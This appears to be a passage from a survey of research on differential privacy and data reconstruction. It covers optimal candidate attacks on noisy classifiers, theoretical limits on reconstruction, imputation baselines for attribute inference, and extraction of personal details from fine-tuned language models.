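To get close to the limit, the adversary needs the probability of the published model given each candidate. In *Ball Differential Privacy*, Margaryan and Gupta (2026) calculate this probability exactly for a simple classifier. The records are embeddings, lists of numbers that a public neural network computes from texts or images. The classifier stores one vector per class, close to the average of that class's records, and assigns each new item to the class with the nearest vector. After training, the operator adds Gaussian noise to the stored vectors once and publishes them.

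Without the noise, an adversary who knows all the other records can solve for the missing one, by scaling the class's vector back up to a total and subtracting the known records. With the noise, the adversary proceeds as follows:

1. List the candidates and give each a prior probability πᵢ.
2. For each candidate, train the classifier on the known records plus that candidate, which gives weights θᵢ.
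3. Compare these weights with the published ones, θ̃, and calculate the score ln πᵢ − ‖θ̃ − θᵢ‖²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest score.

The score equals the logarithm of the posterior plus a constant, so no other attack identifies the record more often. If the priors are equal, the rule picks the candidate whose model is nearest to the published one.

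Margaryan and Gupta ran this attack with ten candidates on seven text and image datasets. They chose candidates from the same class that were far apart. Each result comes from 400 trials.

| ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Limit under pure DP | Limit for this Gaussian noise | Highest measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 86% | 33% | 23% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 60% | 41% |

The Gaussian limits are much lower because ε at such a small δ describes rare, extreme outputs, and a typical output contains far less evidence. The three highest success rates all came from IMDb film reviews. On TREC-6, a collection of questions, the attack's success rate stayed near 10%, the rate for a blind guess, even at ε = 8.

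Margaryan and Gupta designed the attack to test a weaker form of DP called Ball DP. Ordinary DP has to hide the replacement of a record by any other, while Ball DP has to hide only replacements by records of the same class within a chosen distance r, so it needs less noise. With r set to the median distance between records of the same class, accuracy at ε = 2 rose from 27% to 64% on customers' questions to a bank, and from 85.6% to 86.2% on news articles.

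The same ε then gives a weaker guarantee. If Ball DP gives ε = 2 at distance r, ε is about 31 for a record ten times as far away, and the class label is not protected. The lower noise also sometimes helped the attacker. On the CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 8, the attack succeeded 38% of the time when the noise covered the median distance, compared with 28% when it covered the largest distance within a class.

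### Training in many steps

This exact calculation depends on the classifier having a single best set of weights for each dataset, and on the noise being added only once, at the end. The published weights therefore follow a normal distribution around θᵢ.

A large network trained with DP-SGD has neither feature. The noise in each step changes the gradients in all later steps, and the random batches determine which steps use the candidate. To find the probability of the final weights, the adversary would have to add up the probabilities of every combination of batches and noise that could have produced them. No formula exists for this, so the adversary would need to estimate the probability by training models. If 100 models per candidate were enough, a thousand candidates would take 100,000 training runs. The adversary would also have to reduce millions of weights to a manageable score, such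 as the loss on the candidate, which would lose information. Margaryan and Gupta leave multi-step training to future work.

An adversary who sees every training step can avoid this problem. They know the weights at each step, so they can calculate each candidate's gradient and add up the log-likelihoods, as auditors do for a canary.

Swanberg and colleagues measured how much an attack misses when it uses only the final model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD on 100 planted records, each with a known opening and a secret drawn from ten new tokens. Their attack combined the final model's probability for each token with the token's prior. They compared this attack with a simulated ideal one, which is equivalent to seeing every training step if the candidates' gradients do not overlap.

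At ε = 10, the attack on the final model recovered far fewer secrets than the ideal attack, though the two were close at ε = 1 and ε = 100. Swanberg and colleagues suggest that the model learned some secrets early in training and later forgot them. When all secrets were equally likely, the ideal attack almost reached the theoretical limit, so the shortfall at ε = 10 came from the attack on the final model. When the priors were unequal, even the ideal attack stayed below the limit, which may therefore be too high.

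### One limit for attributes and whole records

As the first section described, Kulynych and colleagues prove that a single formula limits attribute inference and reconstruction. The formula treats each attack as a membership test. The adversary makes a guess from the output, and the test answers "in" if the guess matches the target's record. If the target's record played no part in training, the guess matches with probability at most b, the success rate of the best guess made without the output. This is the test's false positive rate. If the record did play a part, the test's true positive rate is the attack's success rate. Let f(b) be the lowest false negative rate that the mechanism permits at a false positive rate of b. The attack can then succeed with probability at most

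1 − f(b).

For Gaussian noise that separates the two hypotheses by μ standard deviations, this becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + μ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Margaryan and Gupta's Gaussian limits follow the same formula. For example, at ε = 2, with b = 10% and μ = 0.448, the formula gives 20%.

The choice of b can greatly change the apparent risk. Kulynych and colleagues describe a "marketer" who guesses a patient's HIV status from how common HIV is in the population, and a "journalist" who first researches the patient. At μ = 1, as for the hundred noisy counts in the first section, the limit is 5.8% if the marketer starts with a 0.5% chance of being right that a patient has HIV, and 39% if the journalist starts with a 10% chance. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organization could make its risk look small by assuming an adversary who knows little. The organization can avoid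 choosing a baseline by reporting the largest possible gain over any baseline, which is 38 percentage points at μ = 1.

Kulynych and colleagues' limits on reconstruction risk are tighter than earlier ones, so a developer can meet the same risk target with about 20% less noise. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with an attacker's gain capped at 15 percentage points. The model reached 70% accuracy when they used their own analysis to set the noise, compared with 52%, barely better than guessing, under an older analysis based on Rényi DP. The more accurate model has a larger ε, so only a developer who limits reconstruction risk instead of ε can get this improvement. Swanberg and colleagues report still tighter limits when the candidates have unequal priors.

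### Rebuilding a record without a list

Rebuilding a photograph from nothing takes far more information than picking it from ten candidates, which takes only 3.3 bits. In *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) calculate how large the privacy budget must be before such a reconstruction becomes possible.

The adversary knows every record except the target's and wants to recover the d numbers in it. If a mechanism satisfies zero-concentrated DP with parameter ρ, its output contains at most ρ nats of information about the record on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Describing d independent numbers takes information proportional to d, so no attack can accurately reconstruct such a record if ρ is much smaller than d.

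For d independent values from a standard normal distribution, their bound simplifies. As a share of the error from guessing zero every time, the mean squared error is at least

e^(−2ρ/d).

The minimum is 82% at ρ = d/10, 14% at ρ = d and 0.25% at ρ = 3d. This holds for every attack and every mechanism that satisfies the guarantee.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that reconstruction becomes feasible above this range by attacking a linear regression whose operator adds noise to the fitted weights. At the exact solution, the gradients of all the records and the regression's penalty term sum to zero. The adversary adds up the known terms at the published weights, which leaves a multiple of the target's record, blurred by the noise. Under reasonable training settings, the squared error falls in proportion to d/ρ. The attack does not determine the record's scale or sign, so the adversary must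 choose between an image and its negative, which is usually easy.

They tested the attack on pictures of elephants and pandas at several resolutions. The error curves for different resolutions coincided when plotted against ρ/d, as the theory predicts. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has d = 12,288. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ρ = 12,288 corresponds to ε ≈ 13,000, whereas ε = 8 corresponds to ρ ≈ 1.05. This result helps explain other researchers' finding that models with very large ε still resisted reconstruction.

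Real records contain less independent information than their length suggests, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If all the records lie in a known s-dimensional subspace, the transition moves to ρ ≈ s. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues saw this with photographs of frogs and trucks when they restricted the attack to the s main directions in which the images vary. With only ten directions, the error stopped falling because ten numbers cannot describe a whole photograph.

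A record described by ten numbers could be exposed at a ρ of around 10, or ε ≈ 31. A patient's diagnosis or membership in the training data can leak at a ρ of around 1, so a budget that keeps an adversary from rebuilding the patient's scan may do nothing to hide either. These thresholds are order-of-magnitude estimates. The successful attack applies only to linear regression, so a large ρ does not show that anyone can reconstruct a record from a neural network.

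### What the adversary could have guessed anyway

Attribute inference is hard to tell apart from imputation, the statistical task of filling in missing values. Age, occupation and postcode are strongly related to income, and a model that has learned these patterns helps an adversary predict the income of people who were not in its training data. Jayaraman and Evans argued in 2022 that many attribute inference attacks on trained models are mostly imputation.

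Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, extend this argument to synthetic data, artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. In a typical attack, the adversary trains a random forest (a standard prediction method) on the synthetic records to predict the unknown column, then applies it to the target. The imputation program MissForest does essentially the same thing.

Golob and colleagues run each attack on people in the generator's training data and on others from the same population who are not in it, to measure how much of the attack's accuracy comes from the target's own record. If an attack is correct for 60% of the people in the training data and 58% of the others, their own records can account for only about two percentage points of its accuracy.

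In a comparison of 14 attacks on 13 methods of producing synthetic or de-identified tables, most of the attacks' success came from patterns in the population. But two tables that revealed the same amount about people outside the training data could differ eightfold in how much they revealed about the training records in particular. A diffusion-based generator mainly exposed people with unusual records, while differentially private generators spread the risk evenly.

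With DP, the attacks became less successful as ε fell below about 10. Between ε = 10 and ε = 1,000, attack scores changed by about one point for most of the six DP generators tested, and by at most 3.5 points. Golob and colleagues attribute this plateau to the generators, which can represent only limited structure however little noise they add. A generator that can store more detail might leak much more at the same ε, so the plateau is not evidence that ε = 1,000 is a useful guarantee.

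A fair baseline must also include what the adversary already knows. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) describes a table of random bits. A system divides each row into pairs of bits and publishes only whether the two bits in each pair are the same. Anyone who has a complete row can check whether it is in the table, so membership leaks almost perfectly. Yet each bit still looks like a fair coin flip, and nobody can guess much more than half of a row from the published results alone. An adversary with a long list of candidate rows that includes the real ones can identify them all, but much of that knowledge came from the list.

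Kaplan and colleagues therefore count a reconstruction only if the guess matches the real dataset more often than it would match a new dataset from the same source. Their definition also assumes the adversary is uncertain about the source, since knowing it completely could amount to having the list. They stress that a system can pass this test and still violate privacy, as the example with paired bits shows.

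### Filling in columns from noisy tables

Swanberg and colleagues tested how much an adversary learns beyond its prior from noisy tables that count how many people have each combination of a few attributes. Many DP generators of synthetic data start from such tables. The experiment used combinations of three attributes, such as being 40, unemployed and unmarried.

Swanberg and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to real data and drew 100 artificial people from it, so that they would know the prior exactly. The adversary knew this network and some of each person's attributes. The attack filled in the unknown attributes from the prior, then adjusted them until the resulting counts matched the published ones as closely as possible.

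At ε = 1, the attack identified the sex of 65 out of 100 people in the American Community Survey data. Guessing from the prior alone was right for 56, so reporting only the 65 would make the leak look far worse than it was. The theoretical limit was 84, with 95% confidence. For most other attributes in the experiment, the limit was at least 80 even at this small ε, mainly because those attributes were already easy to guess.

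Recovering several attributes at once was much harder. At ε = 3, the attack did no better than the prior when recovering more than five columns. Without noise, the same attack recovered an entire column for everyone. Swanberg and colleagues think that attacks designed for exact tables may use noisy ones poorly, so they do not conclude that noisy tables are safe. After these experiments, the most anyone has extracted is still far less than the guarantee permits.

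The method also calculates the baseline for the specific value the adversary guesses. A limit based on the most common value can miss a serious leak. If 18% of people use the same password, such a limit at ε = 1 is about 37% for everyone, so an attack that recovered a third of all randomly generated passwords would appear to comply with the limit. For a random nine-digit password, the limit based on that password's own probability is about 3 in a billion.

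### Personal details in fine-tuned language models

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tried to recover a named person's city, email address and date of birth from a language model. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit, added invented personal details, and extended the questions into conversations in which a chatbot uses those details, for example to edit an email to a doctor. They then used the conversations to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Because the details were invented, the model could not have learned them in pretraining.

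The adversary can see the probability of each token. The COVA method gives the model what the adversary knows about the target and searches for complete answers with high probability, even if their first few characters seem unlikely. For cities and birth dates, it then subtracts the log-probability of the same answer after a general opening such as "The date of birth is". This lowers the rank of answers that the model would give for anybody.

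Furukawa and Oprea used the original model's success as the baseline. For the medical conversations, the table shows how often 50 guesses included the correct answer, both when the adversary knew only the person's name and when they had the whole conversation with the personal details removed.

| Detail | Name only: original model | Name only: fine-tuned | Conversation: original model | Conversation: fine-tuned |
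|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Date of birth | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

Half of the 15.9% for email addresses is therefore not evidence of a leak, because the original model could guess many addresses from names. The city results exclude New York and Los Angeles, which the original model output for almost everyone. The 0.2% for birth dates is about what chance would give, since 50 random guesses include the right date 0.23% of the time if birth dates are spread over 60 years.

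Larger models leaked more. Fine-tuning did not increase the share of email addresses found within five guesses for a 3-billion-parameter model, but it raised that share by 4.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. The attack also worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through its public interface, where fine-tuning raised the share of email addresses found within 50 guesses from 5.5% to 13.2%.

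Furukawa and Oprea treat the gain over the original model as a measure of memorization. But fine-tuning also teaches a model which cities are common in the data and how the invented email addresses look, which would help it guess the details of people who were never in the data. Their results for cities point this way, since an adversary who knew only the person's name and the general format of the conversations gained 14.7 points, and one with the person's actual conversation gained 14.6. Testing the attack on invented people left out of the fine-tuning data, as Golob and colleagues do for synthetic tables, would separate memorization from this general learning.

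They did not test differential privacy, and they discuss DP-SGD only briefly, citing earlier work in which it made models considerably less useful. As a defence, they tested a tool that automatically removes personal details before training. It missed nearly half of the mentions of locations, and the resulting model often wrote placeholders where a name or date should have been. In medical exchanges that required personal details, only 64% of its answers were free of placeholders.

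The recovery rates would also make a weak audit of a DP claim. Even if the targets' own records caused the whole increase from 7.9% to 15.9%, the odds would rise by a factor of only 2.2. That corresponds to an ε of about 0.8, although these models had no DP protection. A test with DP would have to use the person as the privacy unit, because the same invented details appear in several conversations.
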